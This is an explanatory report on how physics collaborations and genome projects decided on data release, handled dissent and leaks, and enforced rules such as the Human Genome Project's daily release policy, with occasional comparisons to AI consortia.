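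ATLAS plans to release 25% of its data five years after each run ends, according to Vivas Albornoz (2024), in *The First Release of ATLAS Open Data for Research*. The first research release, in 2024, covered all the proton collisions of 2015 and 2016, from a run that ended in 2018. CERN's *ATLAS releases 2015 and 2016 proton–proton datasets for public research use* reports that the release contained 7 billion real collision events and 2 billion simulated ones. Members keep exclusive use of the rest for now. Marshall (2024), in *ATLAS Open Data for Research*, hoped that outsiders who wanted the full dataset would treat the public part as a step towards collaboration.

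Outsiders with a specific project can get access to data earlier by becoming short-term associates of ATLAS, if its Executive Board agrees. They may then receive access to data for that project only. ATLAS can also show unpublished plots to developers of simulation software. The physics coordinator first checks that the results are solid and not sensitive, and asks the recipients by email to keep the plots confidential.

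Recent releases have gone beyond the basic promise. ATLAS published a new dataset for teaching in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it had also released a petabyte of simulated collisions, containing 13 billion events (Marshall 2026, *Advancements in ATLAS Open Data*). CMS started releasing research data years before the common policy, and Boyd counted 80 papers based on them by the end of 2023. In April 2026 ATLAS (2026) noted that CMS had recently released some raw data for a project called CICADA. According to *Open Data and AI* (2026), ATLAS will preserve its own raw data but won't publish them on a large scale, because they are too large and too hard to document.

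LIGO and its partners release data after a shorter delay. In August 2025 they released data from the first part of their fourth observing run, about 19 months after that part ended in January 2024. The delay for ATLAS's first research release was more than five years.

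## What happened when physicists disagreed about a release or leaked it?

A physics collaboration can approve a paper that many of its members still doubt. At the end of October 2008, the CDF experiment at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, posted a paper about particle collisions it could not explain. Almost a third of CDF's about 600 members, including some entire university groups, left their names off the paper, according to Physics World's *Fermilab 'ghosts' hint at new particles* (2008).

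### CDF's ghosts

In the puzzling collisions, at least one muon seemed to start outside the beam pipe, more than 1.5 cm from where the beams meet. The analysts, led by Paolo Giromini, called these "ghost" events. *Comments and Reply on: "Study of multi-muon events"* (Bethke, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2010) describes how CDF estimated their number. CDF estimated that ordinary events passed a strict selection 24.4% of the time. Since 143,743 events had passed, it expected about 589,000 ordinary events in total. The sample contained 743,006 events, which left about 154,000 unexplained. But if some kinds of ordinary event passed the selection less often than that, many of the ghosts might be ordinary too.

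CDF's rules let members disagree with a paper without blocking it. Every paper listed all members by default (602 when Grim described the system in *Credit where credit is due*), but members could remove their names from any paper. Internal reviewers, known as "godparents", checked each draft, and the collaboration then had to "bless" it. In this case the review forced the analysts to cut some of their speculation about what the ghosts might be.

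Mark Lancaster of University College London thought the effect was interesting and statistically significant, but removed his name from the paper because the analysis was unfinished. The Oxford group wanted colleagues to finish studying ordinary explanations before publication. In *CDF Ghost Muons*, the CDF member Conway explained that supporters of publication wanted other experiments to look for the same effect, especially D0, the other large detector on the same collider. They also feared that the news was already getting out, according to *Fermilab's CDF Result Sparks Rumors of New Physics* (2008), which cites the blog of another member, Tommaso Dorigo.

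On the evening the paper appeared, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit searched Google for background and found CDF's internal review and a July draft. CDF's misconfigured web server let anyone browse the files. In *Discovery of a New Particle?*, Woit (2008) reports that he warned CDF, which quickly fixed the problem. Dorigo later wrote on the site Science 2.0 that colleagues had also left drafts and meeting slides in public web folders, either accidentally or deliberately.

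The leak's most visible effect was a false accusation. About three weeks before CDF's paper, the theorists Nima Arkani-Hamed and Neal Weiner had predicted something that looked very similar, and Dorigo publicly suggested that they had heard about the result early. He withdrew this in 2009. Weiner told Dorigo that the paper had surprised him so much that he considered changing his flight to China, until he and his colleagues noticed that CDF's events were far too common to fit their theory.

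CDF does not seem to have penalised anyone for leaving the author list. Its co-spokesperson Jacobo Konigsberg said it was natural for some people to feel uncomfortable about signing. The review did not silence the enthusiasts either. Shortly after the collaboration's paper came out, Giromini and six others posted their own paper, which explained the ghosts with three new particles. The collaboration could control what was published in its name, but it could not stop members from publishing their own interpretations once the result was public.

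The doubters turned out to be right. CDF had put the excess at about 12% of its sample, but when D0 checked, it found 0.4%, with an uncertainty larger than the figure itself, as Williams reported in 2009 in *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region*. Dorigo did not think this settled the matter, because D0 was poor at tracking particles whose paths did not lead back to the collision. In 2010 a journal published a short version of CDF's paper with comments from its editors, who shared many of the referees' doubts. CDF conceded that the ghost events most likely had ordinary causes, but said it still couldn't explain why they contained so many muons. No other experiment ever confirmed the effect, and physicists eventually attributed it to CDF's trouble interpreting its own muon signals, according to Science 2.0's *The Multimuon Analysis*.

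Sekula, in *Ghost World*, took the missing names as a reason to read the paper carefully. That inference works because CDF listed everyone by default. At Belle, a Japanese experiment, members had to opt in to each paper, so a name could be missing for reasons other than disagreement. One Belle physicist told Grim that she signed about two thirds of the papers, partly depending on whether she had time to read them. Even at CDF, outsiders could easily overlook the missing names. Woit's first reaction was that the whole collaboration had signed off on the paper, though he added that it might be worth checking the author list. The author list also gave no reasons for the absences, so a reader who noticed 200 missing names still would not know which part of the analysis to distrust.

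### OPERA's majority

Three years later, the smaller OPERA collaboration argued over a much bigger claim. Its detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos, nearly undetectable particles, that had travelled 730 km through rock from CERN. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have. The chance of a statistical fluke was about one in a billion, which persuaded most members, but such a calculation can't account for an unnoticed equipment fault.

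OPERA had about 160 members in 30 groups. After heated discussions in early September 2011, the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, proposed posting a paper and presenting it at seminars immediately, then submitting it to a journal later. A majority voted for the plan, but the vote was not unanimous. Each member then decided whether to sign the paper, and about ten senior people declined, as Physics World reported in *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011). They included Luca Stanco and Caren Hagner, who led the Padua and Hamburg groups. Ereditato argued that outsiders had found no flaw. Hagner replied, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

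The dissenters lost the vote but had some influence on what came next. By October, according to an unnamed member, up to half the collaboration opposed sending the paper to a journal immediately, and OPERA ran more tests before submitting it. The original beam had come in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, so OPERA could not tell whether a given neutrino had left at the start of a pulse or the end. CERN now sent 3-nanosecond pulses, and the 20 neutrinos OPERA detected from them were early by about the same amount as before. Other groups within OPERA also repeated the statistical analysis. Reich reported in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* that Hagner signed in November. Ereditato said that everyone had, according to The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*. The physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, said only that most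 of those who had held out were now on board.

In December 2011, OPERA found that a timing signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer to travel down an 8 km optical fibre than it had in 2006, because of a bad connection. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that a master clock running slightly fast had partly hidden the error, and that the two faults together accounted for the 60 nanoseconds by which the neutrinos had seemed to beat light. In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with its own clocks, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had travelled at the speed of light. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that by June all four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed with this result.

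One of the checks members asked for in September might have caught the fault sooner, because it involved timing the neutrinos differently and measuring the cables very precisely. Stanco said afterwards that OPERA should have done "the famous cable test" before it submitted the paper. The minority had been right to want more checks, but leaving their names off the paper did not give them the power to insist on them.

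On 29 March 2012 the group leaders voted on whether they still had confidence in Ereditato and Autiero. Sixteen voted against them and thirteen for them, with several abstentions, according to an unnamed source in Cold Facts' *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down* (2012). The votes against were 55% of those cast, the same figure that Stanco gave Commissariat in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*. Removing the two men required a two-thirds majority, or 20 of the 29 votes cast. Both resigned anyway, Ereditato within minutes of the result and Autiero the next day.

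Some of their critics objected to the lack of checks, and others to the way the leaders had talked to the press. Stanco complained that they had not made it clear enough that the result was preliminary. In a letter summarised in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012), Ereditato defended the release and blamed the media for sensationalising normal scientific procedure. He had a point, since CERN's original announcement did call for independent measurements. Still, the leaders who had won the vote to release lost their posts, while the people who refused to sign suffered no penalty, and Hagner and Stanco went on leading their groups.

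### Two leaks, one false and one true

In April 2011, an anonymous commenter on Woit's blog posted the summary of an internal ATLAS note that nobody had voted to release, as Live Science reported in *Scientists Abuzz Over Controversial Rumor that God Particle Has Been Detected*. The note claimed to show signs of the Higgs boson, which physicists had built the LHC largely to find, at a mass of about 115 GeV (a unit of particle mass) and about 30 times as often as theory predicted.

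Another commenter on Woit's post, *This Week's Rumor*, pointed out that any ATLAS member could write such a note and circulate it to colleagues without review. A CERN spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Dawn, that the note was genuine but only the first step in a long review. Physics World reported that ATLAS's spokesperson, Fabiola Gianotti, asked people to take only official results seriously.

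The leak mostly inconvenienced ATLAS's own members. Many spent their Easter holiday checking the claim, and one, Gordon Watts, told a reporter that it had made him "quite angry", according to Scientific American. On 8 May, a little over two weeks after the leak, ATLAS published an analysis refuting the claim. ATLAS and CMS found the Higgs boson the following year, with a mass of about 125 GeV.

Some people online accused the note's lead author, Sau Lan Wu, of leaking it for the glory. She denied it, and the source may have been impossible to trace. LHC papers at the time could list up to 3,000 authors, and with that many people a leak is likely even if each person has only a tiny chance of leaking.

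In September 2015, eleven days after LIGO detected its first real signal, the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss, who was not a member of the collaboration, tweeted that he had heard a rumour of a detection. In January 2016 he tweeted that independent sources had confirmed it. LIGO's spokesperson, Gabriela González, replied that the collaboration was still analysing its data and had no results to share. The collaboration submitted its paper on the detection less than two weeks later.

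In early February an email by another outside physicist, Clifford Burgess, appeared on Twitter. Burgess cited people who had seen the paper, and gave the masses of the two colliding black holes and the publication date. The numbers were right, but he named the wrong journal. LIGO held its announcement as planned. It could not discipline Krauss or Burgess, who had never agreed to its rules, and it does not seem to have publicly identified whoever told them.

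Outsiders could do little with either leak because the data stayed inside the collaborations. They couldn't check the ATLAS summary or publish LIGO's discovery first, and they didn't know whether LIGO's signal was real or another drill. By contrast, anyone who has leaked model weights can use them.

But when the public doesn't have the data, that limits what they can do with an official release as well as the damage from a leak. OPERA invited the whole field to find its mistake, but outsiders could not have found a loose connector by reading the paper. OPERA found the fault through its own measurements, and another detector on the same beam provided an independent check.

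Leaks can also change a decision before it is made. At CDF, fear of a leak became an argument for publishing before all the doubters were satisfied. Any member who wants an early release can make this argument, and a leak, careless or deliberate, strengthens it. LIGO kept to its schedule for five months even as the rumours became more accurate. Its members may have found it easier to wait because the signal was so strong that they did not expect to be embarrassed later, whereas CDF's members disagreed about whether they had found anything.

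### When the author list was the problem

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, members of the LHC collaborations disagreed about the author lists on their papers, which normally give every author's name and institute. Some members did not want to appear alongside Russian institutes, several of whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others thought it wrong to strip credit from Russian colleagues who had helped to build and run the detectors and had no say over the invasion.

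Taking one's name off does not help much, because a Ukrainian physicist who did so would have given up the credit while the Russian institute kept it. Outvoting the members who objected was also risky, because a collaboration needs its institutes to keep paying and staffing shifts. A rule like ALICE's two-thirds requirement for changing its publication policy can make such a deadlock worse, because it lets a minority block any new arrangement.

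For about a year, the four main collaborations therefore posted their new papers online under the collaboration's name instead of a list of authors, and held off on final publication in journals. ATLAS usually publishes more than 100 papers a year, so the delay would have affected dozens of papers at that experiment alone. Physicists could still read the results. Junior members were the most likely to suffer, because they needed journal papers with their names on them when they applied for jobs.

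In early 2023 the collaborations settled on a compromise. Physicists at Russian and Belarusian institutes stayed on the author list, but the papers replaced the names of their institutes with a note saying they were affiliated with an institute "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". This met each side's main concern by crediting the physicists without publicizing their institutes. CERN's member states later let the laboratory's agreements with Russia lapse at the end of November 2024, but kept the one with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Russia.

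Removing one's name works as dissent when the objector mainly wants to avoid vouching for something. Lancaster and Hagner thought a claim might be wrong, and removing their names protected their reputations and gave outsiders a hint of their doubts. Removing one's name did not help in 2022, when the objection was to other people's names. It would help even less if a member of an AI consortium believed a model could help someone make a pathogen. If the others published the model, removing that member's name from the announcement would not reduce the danger.

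### Was punishment unnecessary or impossible?

No collaboration in these cases publicly punished a member for dissenting or leaking. The dissenters had broken no rule, because CDF and OPERA let people leave the author list. Punishing them would also have been self-defeating, because readers can learn something from a missing name only if members are free to remove it.

The leaks are harder to explain, but punishment was arguably unnecessary. ATLAS dealt with the false claim within a couple of weeks and LIGO announced its discovery on the day it had chosen, so neither suffered much harm that a penalty could have prevented. Members also had informal incentives to keep quiet, such as authorship.

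But the collaborations could hardly have punished the leakers even if they had wanted to. The ATLAS leak was an anonymous comment that any of thousands of people could have posted. CDF had left its files open to anyone with a search engine, so it could not know who had read them. LIGO had no authority over Krauss. ALICE's strongest formal penalty, suspending an entire institute, would be hard to justify when only one unknown member may have talked.

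Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a collaboration identified a serious leaker and chose to do nothing, and none of these five fits. Dorigo's comes closest. He was a member who wrote openly about CDF's failure to keep its secrets, and his name is still on CDF's 2010 reply to the journal's editors. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because he seems to have written about the result only after it was public, and the author list may simply repeat the one from 2008. The five cases are also famous ones that reached the press, whereas a spokesperson's angry phone call to a team leader would have stayed private.

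It seems most likely that collaborations usually can't catch leakers, and that they manage anyway because a leaked claim does little damage. If ATLAS's note had contained something outsiders could use immediately, the failure to find the leaker would have mattered much more, though finding them would not have undone the leak.

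## How did the Human Genome Project get its members to release data every day?

The leaders of the Human Genome Project worried about members who kept data to themselves, which was almost the opposite of a physics collaboration's problem. Such members were easy to find, but getting everyone to accept daily release was harder. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler recalls that before the project "a successful investigator held onto their own data as long as they could". Finding a single disease gene could take ten years, and the first team to succeed could win both the credit and a patent.

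### A habit from worm genetics

Daily release began among biologists who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues. From 1983, John Sulston built a map of the worm's DNA in Cambridge and shared it with other worm laboratories as it grew, at first on magnetic tapes. Sharing helped the laboratories avoid duplicating work and catch one another's mistakes. They also had little profit to lose by sharing, because nobody expected worm genes to make much money.

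Sequencing machines read short fragments of DNA, and software pieces these together into longer stretches called *assemblies*. Early assemblies had gaps and errors that people had to fix by hand, so until 1993 Sulston and his American partner, Robert Waterston, released only finished sequence. Better software then made unfinished assemblies more reliable, and around the end of 1994 the two men started posting them online. Sulston told Waterston that immediate release of everything was "a key step in gaining the trust of the community".

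Waterston and Sulston did not always meet their own standard of daily release. In January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, Waterston's laboratory in St Louis was posting data nightly, but Sulston's Sanger Centre, the largest sequencing centre in the world, was posting it weekly.

### Four days in Bermuda

The Wellcome Trust called the meeting and chose Bermuda as neutral ground between Britain and the United States. About 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced, and the delegates wanted to avoid sequencing the same parts twice. Sulston and Waterston proposed that centres immediately release every assembled sequence longer than 1,000 bases (the chemical "letters" of DNA).

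Many delegates accepted early release but not daily release. One said that people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. The delegates could have copied the slower schedules of other projects. Some mapping projects had just cut their delay from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project released data within three months.

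In the last session, Waterston led the discussion while Sulston wrote a draft on a whiteboard. The draft called for automatic release of the assemblies, "preferably daily", and immediate submission of finished sequence to the public databases. The published text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, is weaker. Under it, assemblies should be released "as soon as possible", and only "some centres" would release them daily. The text applies to large publicly funded centres, partly to stop them from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the sequence.

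The delegates also hoped to prevent patents on genes whose function nobody yet understood. An inventor can't normally patent something that is already public, so releasing the raw sequence quickly would make such patents much harder to get. Some companies wanted this too. The drug company Merck was worried that other firms' broad patents would obstruct its research, so in 1994 it had announced that it would pay for Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments of human genes and publish them within 48 hours.

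It is unclear how many delegates agreed. The official accounts describe a unanimous vote, but Francis Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Michael Morgan, who hosted the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, remembered dissent. The German, French and Japanese delegates had to consult their funders before they could commit. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes "consternation" among groups that feared their institutions or governments would refuse.

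Some delegates also felt ambushed. Masahira Hattori, from Tokyo, thought most of the British and Americans had known the outline of the rule beforehand. Some had, including Eric Lander, who ran a large American centre and remembered discussing it with Sulston and Waterston. But Jane Peterson, who oversaw sequencing grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), said she had received no warning.

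### The objections

Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He supported open data and had no plans to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machine was working properly. He wrote to Waterston afterwards that most people were "simply being rail-roaded" and that a technical question had become a moral one. Although he had not been there, he later doubted that even a majority had supported the principles.

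Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR) in Maryland, wrote in *Science* that they had no objection to centres choosing nightly release but did not want it "applied across the board". They thought many smaller laboratories could not check their data that quickly, and that scientists should be cautious about using results nobody had reviewed.

David Bentley of the Sanger Centre defended daily release in the same journal. In notes for another meeting that year, he and Sulston called the daily data a "prerelease", which people were free to ignore. The finished sequence would go through the same checks as before. Early release would also reduce duplication and protect the big centres from suspicion that they were exploiting the data before others could see them.

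This answers the worry about quality only if users heed the warning labels. Even finished sequence was not always accurate. In 1997 the project set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and American centres then swapped raw data to check one another's work. The physicist Koonin, who attended the third Bermuda meeting as an observer, wrote in *Report on "Bermuda 3"* (1998) that only 22 of the 36 pieces the centres tested met the standard. He thought the test was too easy, because the checkers already knew the sequence the first laboratory had reported. But this checking fits Bentley's case better than Olson's, since the centres found the errors by letting others examine their data.

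### Turning the vote into a grant condition

The Wellcome Trust met little resistance when it wrote the principles into its grants in 1996, because the leaders of its main grantee, the Sanger Centre, had proposed the rule.

Collins had more trouble at the NIH. An American law, the Bayh-Dole Act, gives universities the first right to patent inventions they make with public money, so the NIH could require its grantees to release data but could not simply forbid them to file patents. On 9 April 1996, just as funding was due to start, the NIH added a condition to its pilot sequencing grants that grantees should release human sequence "as rapidly as possible", but it set no daily deadline. It also discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them. It could have sought a formal exemption from the patent law but never did. Grantees seem to have avoided patenting raw sequence anyway,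 although some of the project's laboratories patented genes whose function they had worked out.

The US Department of Energy, which funded a smaller part of the American project, was less enthusiastic. Aristides Patrinos, who ran its biological research, doubted that nightly release was wise, but recalled that the NIH "could have very easily ignored us" if his department had protested. By 1998 the department was following the rule, though it never issued a formal policy of its own.

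The two big funders' threats to exclude people were believable because the funders could have finished the genome without any other partner. A funder that needed its partners' laboratories would have had to bargain with them over the daily release rule.

### Claiming the next region

Centres also needed to know that nobody else was about to sequence the same stretch of DNA, so the project kept a public index of the regions each centre planned to work on. In 1997 the members agreed that a centre could claim a region for at most a year and that each region had to be at least 1 million bases long. They also agreed that a centre's claims should total no more than about three times the sequence it had released in the previous year, so a centre that withheld data could claim less new DNA.

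Members also had to report each year how much they had finished and how much they had predicted. The table shows some results from the official report of the third meeting, which the National Human Genome Research Institute (2012), part of the NIH, released after a freedom of information request. The last column shows roughly what the claims rule would have allowed each centre next if it had released everything it finished.

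| Centre | Predicted for the year to February 1998 (million bases) | Finished (million bases) | Three times the finished amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger Centre | 35 | 21.4 | 64 |
| Washington University, St Louis | 24 | 19.7 | 59 |
| Whitehead Institute | 20 | 6.9 | 21 |
| Department of Energy centres | 20 | 4.7 | 14 |
| TIGR | 11 | 3.7 | 11 |
| University of Oklahoma | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| All 13 centres | 156.4 | 75.2 | |

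All 13 fell short of their predictions, and together they produced less than half of what they had promised. Oklahoma's limit was below the minimum claim size, so a strict reading of the rule would have barred it from claiming anything.

Publishing the figures also made it harder for centres to exaggerate their output. The Whitehead Institute had reported 2.1 million bases in 1997, but cut this to 80,000 when it counted only finished sequence in the databases. The Department of Energy centres cut theirs from 4 million to just under 1 million. Elbert Branscomb, who directed those centres, called the general method "punishment by public humiliation".

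By 1998 several participants found the limit on claims too restrictive, because they expected to produce far more than they had the year before, and the larger centres wanted to register an interest in whole chromosomes. The members revised the limit, deciding to treat entries in the index as "expressions of interest" instead of exclusive claims and to list long-term mapping plans separately. The Sanger Centre took on all of chromosome 1 but offered to accommodate smaller groups that wanted to work on parts of it.

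The project seems to have made little use of harsher penalties. In 1996 some delegates wondered whether funders should end the grants of laboratories that were "seriously defaulting", but Maxson Jones and colleagues give no example of a laboratory that lost its grant over late data. At the fourth strategy meeting, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, the centres agreed to quarterly reviews and accepted that some regions of the genome might have to be reassigned to other centres to keep the project on time, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute.

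### Germany's nine months

Germany's research ministry had launched its genome programme in 1995, partly to help German industry develop new products. Eight drug and chemical companies, including Bayer and BASF, formed a consortium that paid for a patenting and licensing agency. In return they got early access to a national database in which the programme's laboratories had to deposit their data. A laboratory could ask for up to six months of confidentiality. The companies then had three months to look at the data and negotiate with its owners before it became public.

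The ministry thought this was normal, and the American agencies had themselves allowed six months under their 1992 rule. German companies also had more to lose from immediate release than American ones. In the United States, an inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after publishing a discovery, but European law had no such grace period. The Bermuda rule therefore threatened even patents on genes whose function somebody had worked out.

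At the second Bermuda meeting, in early 1997, delegates objected to the German policy "in the strongest possible terms". Some may have mistakenly thought that the companies were paying for sequencing. On 21 March, Collins and Patrinos wrote to Frank Laplace at the ministry, insisting on rapid release "without prior exclusive access" for anyone. They warned that Germany's programme would not count as part of the Human Genome Project if the restrictions continued (National Human Genome Research Institute files, 1997). They also had a political reason to be strict. Branscomb recalled that some American politicians had initially supported daily release only on the condition that other governments accept the same rule.

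The ministry was under pressure at home too. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing groups and had trained in Sulston's laboratory, attacked the policy on television and radio. He threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could put his data online immediately. Rosenthal was willing to work with industry. At the time he was arranging to spend half his working hours running a research institute funded by Schering, one of the eight companies, and he assured Morgan that the job would not affect his data release.

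The ministry informally suspended the companies' early access in March 1997, the same month as the letter, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved. In May the ministry invited the leading Americans and Britons to a meeting in Bonn, but none came. By the third Bermuda meeting, in early 1998, it had formally lifted the restrictions on the sequencing groups, and delegates applauded. Other laboratories in the German programme stayed under the old policy until 2004.

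The ministry later said its main aim had been to spare German scientists trouble and keep them equal members of the project. If excluded, they would have lost their place in the best-known project in biology, though they could still have downloaded the data like anyone else. The ministry also gave up little, since it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

### Japan, France and China

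Japan's research agency let its laboratories release unfinished data whenever they liked, but finished sequence had to go through the agency's own database. By 1998, laboratories had up to three months to submit it, and the agency took about three more to check it. Some delegates suspected the agency was using this time to look for patents.

In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan wrote to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a senior Japanese geneticist who did not run any of the sequencing laboratories. They complained that only one of the four centres, Yoshiyuki Sakaki's, was following the rule for unfinished data, and that the agency held finished data for "an undefined period". They hinted that international cooperation would suffer if this continued. The letter was not entirely fair. Hattori later recalled that a second centre, at Keio University, was also releasing its unfinished data, and the agency's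 delay was about three months according to the official report of that year's meeting.

The Japanese funders never adopted a written policy of daily release. In October 1998 Sakaki took charge of a new programme and released both finished and unfinished data, while two of the other groups completed their existing grants under the old rules. Sakaki called the arrangement a "non-written agreement". It let the agency make an exception without publicly admitting that its policy had been wrong, but it made compliance depend on one trusted scientist.

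French officials wanted patents too, but Jean Weissenbach, who ran the national sequencing centre, Genoscope, avoided a confrontation. Genoscope immediately released data from its own projects, including its work on human chromosomes 3 and 14. For joint projects with other laboratories, the research ministry decided case by case, and Weissenbach admitted that, unlike the Sanger Centre, he could not impose terms on collaborators. This hardly affected human genome data, because none of the joint projects involved human DNA. France had no formal policy of daily release either. "I think it was easier to just follow the rules," Weissenbach said.

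China's case was simpler, because the project's leaders could insist on daily release before they let it in.

Rosenthal, Sakaki and Weissenbach all wanted to release their data, but in each country a government body that hoped for patents stood in the way. These scientists could cite foreign pressure when they argued for release at home. An AI consortium trying to stop a partner from publishing a model might have no such allies, because the partner's own researchers may be the people who most want to publish.

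The same gap between scientists and governments came up at the end of the 1998 meeting. A significant number of members had already left when the rest voted to extend the rule to the mouse genome. Those remaining then urged all publicly funded sequencing projects to release data immediately, but stressed that they were speaking "as individual scientists". Sakaki seems to have agreed about the mouse, but said that accepting the rule for Japan was "beyond my responsibility".

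### How daily was daily release?

In *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, Guyer, an NIH official, described the standard as releasing assemblies of 1,000 to 2,000 bases within 24 hours. Many laboratories did not meet it. In 1997 some were releasing data only every three months because of technical problems, and the leaders of some centres never tried to release data daily. According to the official report of the 1998 meeting, some American centres still did not fully comply, although the rule was by then a condition of their funding.

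The project's leaders made the rule easier to follow over time. In 1997 they raised the threshold for release from 1,000 to 2,000 bases. In 1999 they concentrated the work in five large centres, four of them American, which had the staff and computers to post data every night. But when the consortium published its draft of the genome in 2001, it said that the data had been "updated daily throughout the project", which was not true of every laboratory.

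The delays did little damage, because data released after a few weeks still came out long before a journal article would have. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that release before publication mattered much more than release every day, and that the daily standard survived partly because people treated it as an ideal.

### Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It would release data every three months, sell subscriptions to a fuller database and patent selected genes. Adams joined him less than three months after attending the third Bermuda meeting.

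The project could do very little to stop Celera, which had private money and its own new sequencing machines and so did not need a grant or a place in the index. Celera also had free access to everything the public laboratories posted, while they could not see its data. The project's leaders also could not count on their own members' loyalty. Patrinos and others at the Department of Energy considered working with Celera in 1998, but the plan collapsed when the Wellcome Trust found out.

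The project's funders left the public data unrestricted and tried to outdo the company. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, the public laboratories bought the same new machines as the company, and the project moved its deadline for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003, with a rough draft due before that.

Daily release also became an argument for public funding. At a hearing in June 1998, some members of Congress questioned whether taxpayers still needed to fund the project. Collins pointed out that Celera had promised to release data only quarterly, a weaker standard than the public project's, and could abandon that promise if its shareholders changed their minds. Waterston later doubted that the Bermuda agreement would have had the same impact without Celera as a rival.

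Collins was right to be wary, because Celera never released its data quarterly, and most users needed an expensive subscription to see more than 1 million bases. Birney told colleagues in *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers* (December 2000) that *Science* had agreed to publish Celera's paper even though the company would keep the data on its own website. Academics could use the data for free but could not get them from the public databases. Celera's assembly also used the public project's sequence, and the two sides argued for years about how much the assembly had depended on it. Partly because of this dispute, funders and scientists later drew up rules on who may publish first from shared data.

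The race ended in a negotiated tie, announced at the White House in June 2000, and the two sides published their drafts a day apart in 2001. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that the public project had sequenced first with genes that had been under Celera's restrictions. The public genes attracted 20–30% more scientific citations, and companies and laboratories developed more diagnostic tests from them by a similar margin. This is good evidence for open data, but it does not show that the data had to come out every night, because monthly releases would also have been more open than Celera's terms.

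## Can a genomics consortium control what others do with its data?

The Human Genome Project could threaten to exclude members, but it had no such power over outsiders who downloaded its data. Celera broke no rule when it built its assembly partly from the public sequence. Some later projects asked outside users to let the producers of the data publish first. Others gave the data only to people who had signed an agreement, mainly to protect the people who had provided the DNA.

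### Asking users to wait

*Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras 2010) lists five concerns behind genomic release policies. Two of them, letting data producers publish first and speeding up science, often conflict.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust convened about 40 sequence producers, data users, database managers, editors and funders in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. They agreed that large projects meant to serve the whole field should keep releasing data immediately and should publish a description of their plans. In return, users would cite the source and leave the producers a fair chance to publish the first large-scale analysis. The participants called this "tripartite responsibility", shared by funders, producers and users.

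Funders could enforce the producers' responsibilities, as they had with daily release. Users' compliance depended on courtesy, because anyone could still download the data without signing anything. The wording also left room for honest disagreement. Looking up one gene was clearly within the rules and rushing to publish a comparison of every gene in the genome was not, but many projects fell in between.

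In May 2009 more than 100 people met in Toronto to extend the arrangement to other kinds of data, such as measurements of proteins. In a statement that *Nature* published that September, they asked producers to announce their intended analyses and timetable in a form that others could cite. They asked users whose plans overlapped to contact the producers and let them publish the first "global" analysis. They also asked journal editors to give authors and referees guidance on papers that used other people's unpublished data.

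Only editors can stop a paper under this arrangement, but the statement contained no request that they do so, and an author rejected by one journal could try another. The etiquette probably works best between laboratories that expect to deal with each other again. A statistician from another field who will never need a favour from the sequencing centre has little to lose by ignoring it.

### HapMap's licence

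The International HapMap Project tried to control the use of its data with a contract. Laboratories and funders in six countries launched the project in October 2002 to catalogue common differences in human DNA, using samples from 270 people in Nigeria, Japan, China and the United States. They wanted to find *haplotypes*, sets of neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together, because these make it much cheaper to search for genes involved in disease.

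The project released each person's variants before it had enough of them to work out the haplotypes. Its leaders feared that a company would combine these early data with its own, identify the haplotypes first and patent them, which might stop other people from using the project's results. Users therefore had to register and click to accept a licence. They promised not to seek patents that would restrict others' access to the data, and to share the data only with people who had accepted the same licence. The idea came from open-source software, where some licences require anyone who passes on a program to pass on the same freedoms.

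The licence was meant to keep the data open. But the second promise kept them out of the public databases where most geneticists would look, because users of those databases had not clicked to accept the licence.

The consortium dropped the licence in December 2004. By then it had released so much data that anyone could work out the haplotypes, which made them very hard to patent. No lawsuit tested the licence, so it is hard to say whether it deterred anyone or whether nobody had seriously planned to patent the haplotypes.

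### A paper three weeks too early

NIH's 2007 policy on genome-wide association studies set a fixed period of exclusive publication rights. These studies compare hundreds of thousands of markers in the DNA of people with and without a condition. Approved researchers could download the data from NIH's database, dbGaP, as soon as it was posted, but for the next twelve months only the scientists who had collected it could publish analyses.

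One of these datasets came from an addiction study called SAGE and was under embargo until 23 September 2009. At the end of August, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published online a paper by a Yale-led team that had obtained the data legitimately. The paper linked a gene called PKNOX2 to substance dependence in women of European origin. The team retracted it in September, before the embargo ended.

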